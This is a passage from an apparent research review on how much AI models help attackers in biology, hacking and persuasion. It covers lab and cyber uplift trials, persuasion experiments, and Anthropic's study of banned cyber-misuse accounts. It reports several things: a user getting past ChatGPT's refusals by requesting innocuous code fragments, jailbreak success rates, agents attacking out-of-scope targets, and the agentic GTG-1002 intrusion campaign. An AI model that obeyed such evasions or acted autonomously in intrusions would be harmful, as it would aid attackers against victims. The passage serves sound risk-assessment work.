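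AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper containing the key method, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of AI. If they are right, much of AI's help on this kind of task comes from finding the right source, and a better-informed attacker would gain less from it. The result is weak evidence, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

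AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The novices could have matched the model by copying its answers, but 83 per cent of them tried to check what the models told them, and they may have rejected good advice. On one general test, Humanity's Last Exam, people with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model scored 21. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that human judgement helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full, which might explain some of their lead.

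### Why both results can be true

Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two trials, since a U of 3.4 lies above the whole interval from the laboratory. Participants in a written test succeed by submitting a good answer from the model, while those in a laboratory still have to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and repeat the step. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look.

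The task results from the laboratory trial don't fit neatly with the explanation many accounts give, which is that AI failed to help participants with tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to put into words). Growing cells relies heavily on tacit skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it. More than four in five people in both groups failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group asked for materials sooner on this task but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

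*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examines the participants' conversations with the models. It concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result is therefore less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice with a better model, while a person may need months to acquire hands-on skill. But accurate advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory, and only another laboratory trial could measure how much the better advice helps novices.

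Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Untrained people did succeed at growing cells, which supports this argument. But only 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, which is evidence that basic skills are still hard to combine. AI also seems to help working scientists less with physical work than with other research. Hall describes a report on this by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in Scientific American's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

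### Trials with experts

The first controlled studies of biological uplift tested written plans. In 2024 RAND had 36 people with varied levels of expertise plan a biological attack with or without AI, and found little difference between the plans. The models' refusals limited their usefulness. OpenAI gave tasks about making a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of them use a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones, but they introduced the comparison with an internet-only group that the MIT class exercise had lacked.

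AI companies now publish the results of such trials in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The 12 people with the model earned an average of 64% of the available points, and the six with only the internet earned 37%, a ratio of about 1.7.

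The graders also looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of them, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two. The score rose a great deal, but there were still no protocols that would have worked as written. A skilled biologist might find and fix some of these errors during the experiment, so the true chance of success is probably above zero, though Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people using it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with novices.

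Anthropic judges uplift against the tools available in 2023. Because this baseline stays fixed, it avoids the weakness of Reflection AI's comparison with a rival model. The laboratory trial instead measured how much AI helped beyond what the internet offered in 2025.

Later tests gave the biologists more help with using AI. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking five teams to plan a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. Every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI expert on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams with one, and Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might replace rare expertise.

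The ranking is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, and they might sometimes do so even if it made a small difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, using five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists' work. Together, the results suggest that AI made up for much of the missing specialist knowledge on this task. Neither exercise had a group without AI, so they can't show how large the gap would have been without it. The claim that the June teams did in 16 hours what would otherwise take an average of 72.5 working days also comes from the graders' estimates.

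Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and invented some figures, and that users with the expertise to challenge it caught more of its errors. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace the few world-leading specialists a weapons programme would need. It objects that the conclusion rests on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. The ratings vary a lot. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

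### Disputes over whom to test and how

Some critics of the Active Site trial think novices were the wrong people to test. They argue that experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a dangerous model might help them long before it helps a novice. Developers who wait for novices to succeed may therefore notice the danger too late. The critics also point out that past attackers have included trained scientists.

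The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. The United States has perhaps 200,000 people with biology doctorates in a population of over 300 million, or about one for every 1,500 other people. If people in both groups were equally likely to want to cause a pandemic, an expert would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed before experts became the greater danger. That is impossible for an easy attack, because an expert's chance of success cannot exceed 100 per cent. It becomes plausible when the attack is so hard that a novice might have a 1 in 100,000 chance and an expert 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times as high. Which group is the greater danger therefore depends on how hard the attack is. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, agrees that researchers should start piloting expert trials. He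 warns that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

Another objection is that participants used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This only partly answers the objection, because the amount of AI use was not randomly assigned, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. Pairing each biologist with an AI expert, as Anthropic did, gives a better idea of what a skilled user could achieve, but a less realistic one of what someone could achieve alone.

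Real attackers may also have more time and stronger motives than volunteers paid by the hour plus a bonus for finishing. Active Site allowed 156 hours, banned study outside the sessions and stopped participants from asking anyone for advice. An attacker could spend a year on the work and write to specialists under a false pretext. But Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to avoid the police. More time would also help people without AI. The measured uplift would grow if the extra time let the AI group turn its early lead into finished work, but if nearly everyone finished eventually, AI would mainly save time.

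The hardest objection to answer is that models age quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Anthropic has reported that Claude went from below expert level to well above it on a virology test within a year. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the test on which novices using mid-2025 models had scored 28 per cent. The control group's results will stay useful for longer because they show how well novices do without AI, which researchers previously had to guess.

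Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and Righetti would like a new one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he expects later ones to be faster and says that adding another model costs little once participants are in place. Between trials, developers would rely on written tests, and they would tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial gave worrying results. He acknowledges that this approach works only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

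## Trials of hacking skill and of persuasion

Active Site's novices worked with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A hacking trial can be more realistic, because participants can break into real computers that researchers have set up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run such a trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that chatbots helped participants complete a whole attack. Four weeks later, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved the same challenges with almost no human help.

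### The RAND trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three attack chains. They ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Each chain was a series of questions leading to a finished attack, so completing one counts as end-to-end success. RAND gave half of the participants, chosen at random, access to AI, and the other half worked without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

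On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates for completing the chains as generally not statistically significant, and the trial was small for this purpose. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices in each group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their gain could be as wide as −4 to +40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain. The ratio U for an 18-point gain also depends on the completion rate without AI. A rise from 10 to 28 per cent gives a U of 2.8, while a rise from 50 to 68 per cent gives 1.4.

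Almost nobody completed the harder chains, either without AI or with eight hours to use the chatbots of 2025, so this result is firmer than the one on the easiest chain.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ratios also compare only people who finished, who were not a random subset of the participants. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the ratios would understate the time AI saved any one person.

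Aguirre and colleagues think the larger gains for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker people more than stronger ones. However, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained most from AI agents and less skilled teams did worse. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. Teams were not randomly assigned to use them, so the contest is weak evidence about who benefits, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on the RAND pattern.

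The models' refusals held some participants back. Half of the AI group had at least one request refused, and one in five of the group needed three or more follow-ups. Active Site had used models without the usual safety classifiers, so its trial came closer than RAND's to measuring what the models could do, while RAND's better reflected what a member of the public could get out of them. An attacker with an open-weight model that never refuses might have gained more than these participants did.

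### Help in starting and help in finishing

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would help at every step. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both.

In the harm formula, help in finishing an attack raises P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while help in starting one can raise N, the number of attempts, because it brings in people who would otherwise have given up in the first hour. A trial can't measure how many newcomers AI would attract, because everyone in it has already agreed to try. The answers to the early questions can show only a trace of this effect.

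Suppose 1,000 people are curious about hacking, and 100 of them get past the first step without AI and 500 with it. If 1 per cent of those who get past it succeed, AI raises the number of successful attackers from one to five. If no one completes the later steps, as almost no one did in the harder chains, the extra 400 people add no successes. They might still cause trouble for defenders, and RAND advises companies to expect more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known flaws.

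Researchers can also underestimate how much AI helps with later questions if they count only the participants who reached them. Suppose 20 of 40 novices without AI pass the first question, and 14 of those 20, or 70 per cent, pass the second. In the AI group, 32 of 40 pass the first question, because AI helps 12 weaker participants who would otherwise have failed it. AI also helps everyone with the second question, so 16 of the 20 stronger participants pass it instead of 14, and 4 of the 12 weaker ones instead of 2. The pass rate among those who reached the second question is then 20 out of 32, or about 63 per cent, which is lower than without AI even though AI helped both kinds of participant. A fair comparison counts everyone who began, so 20 of 40 succeed with AI and 14 of 40 without.

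### From a chatbot to an agent

A participant with a chatbot has to describe the problem, type the suggested commands, notice when something has failed and report back. If the participant gets stuck, a correct answer doesn't help. An agent runs the commands and reads the results itself, so a trial of people with chatbots is weak evidence of what an agent would do.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models operate a computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, including the chains that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in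 only when a process hung.

One of the models found a target that a different model had already partly broken into and built on that progress, so the cost and time somewhat understate what a fresh attack would have required. A bigger limitation is that no novices took part in the second test. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible given how little the researchers contributed, but some beginners might fail to install it or misjudge when to intervene.

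The people who worked without AI in the first trial are still a useful baseline. They almost never completed the harder chains, so the agent's success on those chains implies a very large U, although the measured uplift from chatbots had been close to zero. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a month after the trial ended and three months before RAND published the results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have almost quadrupled in the nine months between August 2025, the date of the trial's best models, and publication in May 2026.

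Much stronger models have appeared since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did in any run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching.

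That last condition also applied to RAND's second test. Sperisen and colleagues argue that challenges without defenders are becoming too easy to be informative, and that future tests need people who can detect the agent and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results will depend on the defenders' skill.

AISI switched off the safeguards of the two Astra models, so its result, unlike RAND's first one, does not show what the public can do with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, would still get through at least once 59 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers high-risk.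 Attackers can also avoid refusals by choosing another model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the model in RAND's second test, on narrow hacking tasks. Narrow tasks are easier than whole attacks, but the comparison suggests that people could download a model close to Opus 4.6 within about four months of its release.

### People working with an agent

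In *Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave people an agent instead of a chatbot. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. They randomly chose one person in each pair who could use Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical network. The researchers also had the same agent attack the network on its own, which is the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

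| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Mean score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

U for reaching the internal network is 4.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 13. This effect is far clearer than any in the RAND trial, which had four times as many participants. The participants in this trial already knew how to test a network, and the agent did much of the work for those who had it. But the highest individual score came from someone without AI, and the unaided group made 11 serious findings that nobody with the agent made.

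The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it but never got past the internet-facing machines. It seems to have needed a person to tell it where to look next. This is tentative, because the researchers describe only one run without human help and a stronger model might have needed no direction. In RAND's second test, stronger models working on more sharply defined tasks needed almost no direction.

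Yu and colleagues recorded 505 actions against forbidden targets in the group with AI and 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505. Attacking forbidden targets is a serious failing in a professional tester. A criminal has no agreed scope, but probing machines at random makes an intruder easier to notice. Nobody was defending this network, so the trial did not test whether these participants would have been caught. People using the same model also tended to follow similar routes, so a defender who learned the model's habits might be able to stop many attackers at once.

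Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, of whom 159 had used AI for it in the past year. Of these users, 8.8 per cent mainly used a chat interface and 54 per cent mainly used general coding agents. RAND's first trial therefore tested a way of working that few practitioners now favour, though novices may have different habits.

### Letters and propaganda articles

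Participants in a hacking trial act as the attacker, while those in a persuasion trial act as the target, and researchers measure whether a message changes what they do or believe. An attacker's skill doesn't affect the result of a persuasion trial, because the researchers write the model's instructions and deliver the message themselves.

In their 2020 experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent US state legislators letters written by students and by GPT-3, a model that preceded ChatGPT. The students wrote about six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 based its letters on their examples. *Probably needs to be a law* (The Intermountain, 2023) gives the total as 32,398 messages, or between four and five for each legislator, but wrongly describes them all as AI-written. Kreps and Kriner report in an account for Brookings, a US research organisation, that response rates to the two kinds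 of letter differed by only 2 per cent overall, and not at all on three of the six issues.

The legislators' offices received these messages among their ordinary post, so the experiment allowed for messages going unread. Its weakness is that it measured replies. A reply shows that an office treated the letter as worth answering, perhaps as a matter of routine, but doesn't show that a legislator changed a view or a vote. GPT-3 did no better than the students, so any uplift would come from sending more letters for the same money. The researchers set the number of letters themselves and did not test what happens when an office receives thousands.

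In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024) measured how many people agreed with propaganda's claims after reading it. They took six English-language articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably backed by Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. The study had 8,221 US respondents, according to Stanford HAI, the university institute that funded it. A control group read only the claims that the articles argued for, which showed how many people would agree without reading any propaganda (Stanford HAI, *The Disinformation Machine*).

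GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. When a person edited the instructions and discarded the weaker articles, the rest were on average at least as persuasive as the originals. U for persuasion was about 1 when measured against real propaganda, which is a much better baseline than the students' letters. The benefit to a propagandist would be lower cost, though the best results still required some human work.

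Dolan (2025) describes a later study of a Russian-backed website whose output increased after it adopted AI, without becoming less persuasive. This result fits the experiment's main finding and comes from a real campaign. Goldstein warned against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI. He told Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, that the wider effect would depend on countermeasures and other changes in how people get information.

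### Conversations about politics

The models in both of those experiments are now very old, and they could only write a message, without responding to the reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested models that could reply to people's arguments. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final ratings between people whom the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

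The conversations took nine minutes on average, and their average effect was 9.4 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

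Tailoring messages to the individual, a common public worry, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. The training that developers give a model after its initial training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

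Hackenburg and colleagues also made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, more persuasive. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it judged most likely to change the participant's mind. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems outside any developer's control. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations from the experiments. Besides a laptop, a propagandist would need substitutes for both that model and its training data.

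Some methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a system combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. A propagandist might not mind the false claims, but they may not be what persuades people. Telling a Llama model to invent information led it to make more false claims but did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

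The trial had no human persuaders, so it can't give a value for U. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so many facts so quickly, but they didn't test this.

### Persuasive power and reach

The three experiments made different assumptions about whether the target would pay attention.

| | Letters to legislators | Propaganda articles | Political conversations |
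|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 7,132 state legislators | 8,221 US survey respondents | 76,977 paid UK participants |
| Compared with | Students' letters | Real propaganda, and no article | No persuasive conversation |
| Outcome | Whether the office replied | Agreement with the article's claim | Change in agreement |
| Could the target ignore the message? | Yes | Largely no | Largely no |

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded those who failed a short writing test. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but conversations lasted seven on average, which suggests that many found them interesting. However, these people had already agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues name attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice, since it is unclear how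 many people would choose to have a long, detailed political argument with a machine.

In an invented example, a million people see a link to an article, 5 per cent read it to the end and their opinions move by 7 points. Another million see an invitation to chat, 0.5 per cent accept and their opinions move by 10 points. Averaged over each million, the shift is 0.35 points for the article and 0.05 for the chat, so the article has seven times the effect even though it is less persuasive to those who read it. A survey experiment would rank the chat higher, because paying people to take part removes the step at which the chat loses almost everyone. The NYU researchers similarly removed a step when they started their ransomware inside the victim's computer.

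Each participant heard a single advocate and answered straight afterwards, whereas a real audience would also hear from the other side. Such outside influences may explain some of the fading of the effect over the month, and a campaign could try to offset that fading by repeating its message.

AI does make conversation much cheaper, and its uplift may come from that. A million nine-minute conversations would take people 150,000 hours. But the 400 employees of the Russian campaign around the 2016 election could have held that many in a little over nine weeks, working on this full-time, 40 hours a week. Getting a million voters to spend nine minutes arguing with a stranger would have been harder, and none of these trials measured whether AI helps with that.

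## What AI companies and security firms see cyberattackers do

Unlike trials, in which researchers choose the tasks, records of real use show which tasks attackers choose. AI companies hold some of the most detailed records, because anyone who attacks with a company's model leaves a log of requests. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for cyber misuse of Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into.

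### The 832 accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts it banned that year, leaving out those with too little detail to classify. They matched the techniques described in a written summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

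The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude for some of the main activities.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, chiefly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Disabling or getting around security tools | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a breached network | 6.5% |

These figures describe the better-documented cases, so they probably under-represent people whom Anthropic banned after one blocked request, who would have left little to classify. The coding also records what people asked Claude to do, which is not always what they then did to a victim.

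Still, attackers were asking for help where it could save them a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated that preparing malicious software and other materials accounts for about 36 per cent of the cost of an attack. The 6.5 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because attackers inside a network may not have needed Claude, may have distrusted it with live work, or may have used another model.

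### How Anthropic scored the risk

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

Risk = threat (0 to 35) + vulnerability (0 to 35) + impact (0 to 30)

The threat part covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they seemed, how they avoided detection and what other intelligence suggested about them. Claude graded their skill from their prompts and tool use. The vulnerability part covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how the person accessed the model. Programming interfaces and agents such as Claude Code get more points because they can automate actions. The team assessed impact by combining the scores of automated safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the consequences.

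A model graded the skill of the people who misused it, but these grades had little effect on how the accounts ranked. When Guru and colleagues removed them from the score, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical). This test doesn't check the rest of the score. The impact part counts potential harm as well as actual harm, so an account can score highly without a known victim.

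The score does not measure uplift, though Guru and colleagues sometimes treat it as if it did. Attackers get points for clear intent and for hiding from detection, neither of which depends on AI. An expert who would have succeeded just as easily without Claude could score higher than a beginner who could have done nothing without it.

The 54 people who used Claude to move through a network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Guru and colleagues found that this use of Claude was a better marker of a high score than technical skill or the number of techniques, both of which correlated only weakly with the rest of the score. They conclude that the most dangerous users are those who use the model during the live part of an attack. The finding may be partly circular, because a scoring system based on how much harm a request could do will tend to give live intrusion more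 points than preparation.

### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. If the accounts were split evenly between the halves, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase would be about 16 to 29 percentage points. Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

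They acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. It could even account for all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 riskier ones used Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic caught 20 per cent of each group, or 200 low-risk attackers and 100 riskier ones. In the second half, it caught 20 per cent of the low-risk attackers and 50 per cent of the riskier ones, or 200 and 250. The riskier group's share of those caught would have risen from 33 to 56 per cent without any change in the attackers.

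These catch rates are invented. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones, and Anthropic can only estimate them because it doesn't know which attackers it missed.

Guru and colleagues cite a change in people's requests as evidence that attackers changed their behaviour. Requests to map the user accounts on a network rose by 8.9 per cent and requests to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2 per cent, while requests to develop capabilities fell by 12 per cent and requests for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. But the mix of requests would have shifted in the same direction if Anthropic had only become better at catching people who work inside live networks. A fairer test would apply the same detection rules to the logs from both halves.

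Anthropic also released stronger versions of Claude during the year, and the score rises with how far the model could enable the harm. The same request could therefore have scored higher in March 2026 than in March 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model rather than from a change in the attackers or their goals.

Since the study, Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour associated with high scores. This should help it catch dangerous users but will make later figures even harder to compare with the study's.

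### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One account holder, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic disclosed the group's campaign in November 2025. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, the Chinese-backed group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security-testing tools so the model could run them. Guru and colleagues describe how Claude then mapped the targets' internet-facing systems, broke in through a flaw in a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through the victim's cloud network. It adapted to unexpected systems, and it sorted and compressed tens of thousands of internal records ready for removal.

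People set the overall direction and stepped in at four to six decision points per target, or only 120 to 180 across 30 targets. They also directed the final download of the stolen data. Guru and colleagues suggest that the operators made the consequential choices themselves and delegated the rest.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If human labour were the group's only limit, the same staff could have attacked five to ten times as many targets (1 ÷ 0.2 and 1 ÷ 0.1). The true figure is probably lower, because spies also need worthwhile targets, hidden infrastructure and people to read what the agent collects. The AI's share of the work also doesn't measure the chance of success. The group broke in on a few of 30 attempts, which might be better or worse than its usual record.

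Counting techniques would not have singled out the GTG-1002 campaign. It used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. MITRE's catalogue lists actions, such as stealing a password, but doesn't record who decided on each action or how quickly the next followed. An attacker who asked a chatbot for 30 scripts and ran them by hand over two months would have the same list as one whose agent chose and ran the same 30 in an afternoon, though the second would have time for many more attempts. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this kind of automation.

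Guru and colleagues' own score ranked GTG-1002 highest, but they published the scoring method after Anthropic's investigators had uncovered the group's campaign and its victims. The score also includes the investigators' view of the consequences. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the method would have identified the group early.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security professionals learned from the disclosure, while others dismissed it as "marketing noise", according to *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the market research firm Forrester. Forrester agrees that such reports are marketing, meant to persuade business customers that the AI company can detect and stop abuse. But it argues that ignoring them would be a mistake, because only the companies that run the models can see this kind of activity.

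The doubts are hard to settle because the 80 to 90 per cent figure depends on logs that Anthropic holds. Investigators at a victim organisation can confirm a break-in, but they can't tell from their own records whether a person or a model typed the commands, or how much of the work each did.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues partly answered this question with a stage-by-stage account of what the AI and the operators did. Anthropic also says it shares technical indicators, the traces an attacker leaves behind, with partners in government and industry. Those partners can check their own networks for them, which would test whether the attacks took place but not how autonomous the AI was.

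It could also become harder to identify the group behind an attack, which analysts often do from the group's habitual techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state-linked groups from China, Russia and North Korea. The agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten experiments, and between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques each agent used appeared in MITRE's profile of the group it was imitating. The researchers, several of whom work for a company that sells security AI, conclude that this method of attribution is collapsing. That conclusion is too strong, because many groups share the same common techniques, and an agent that wasn't told to imitate anyone might also have matched the profiles fairly well. Still, if many attackers use the same few models, their techniques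 may well become harder to tell apart.

### From old playbooks to new exploits

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before the GTG-1002 disclosure, was much less alarming. It reports that OpenAI had exposed more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, and it saw no evidence of new tactics.

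OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking developer who tried to have ChatGPT write malicious software. When the model refused, he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which he probably assembled elsewhere. Chinese-language users asked for small changes of tone and wording in their phishing emails, but left in implausible contact details that made the emails recognizable as phishing. OpenAI judged that the model brought them "incremental efficiency".

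It also found no evidence that the Russian-speaking developer had gained any capability that he could not have got from public sources. This finding addresses what he could have done without AI, which company reports seldom discuss, but it rests on judgement. Public code may still take a week to find and adapt. If ChatGPT reduces that to an hour, it really helps him, even though the capability is not new.

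Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a bigger change in November 2025. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that calls on AI to alter its behaviour as it runs. Google's and OpenAI's accounts may differ partly because the companies had different evidence. OpenAI was describing requests to its own models and could not verify what people did elsewhere. Google also draws on its security firm Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, so it sees some attacks that used other companies' models.

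In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login on a popular tool for managing computers.

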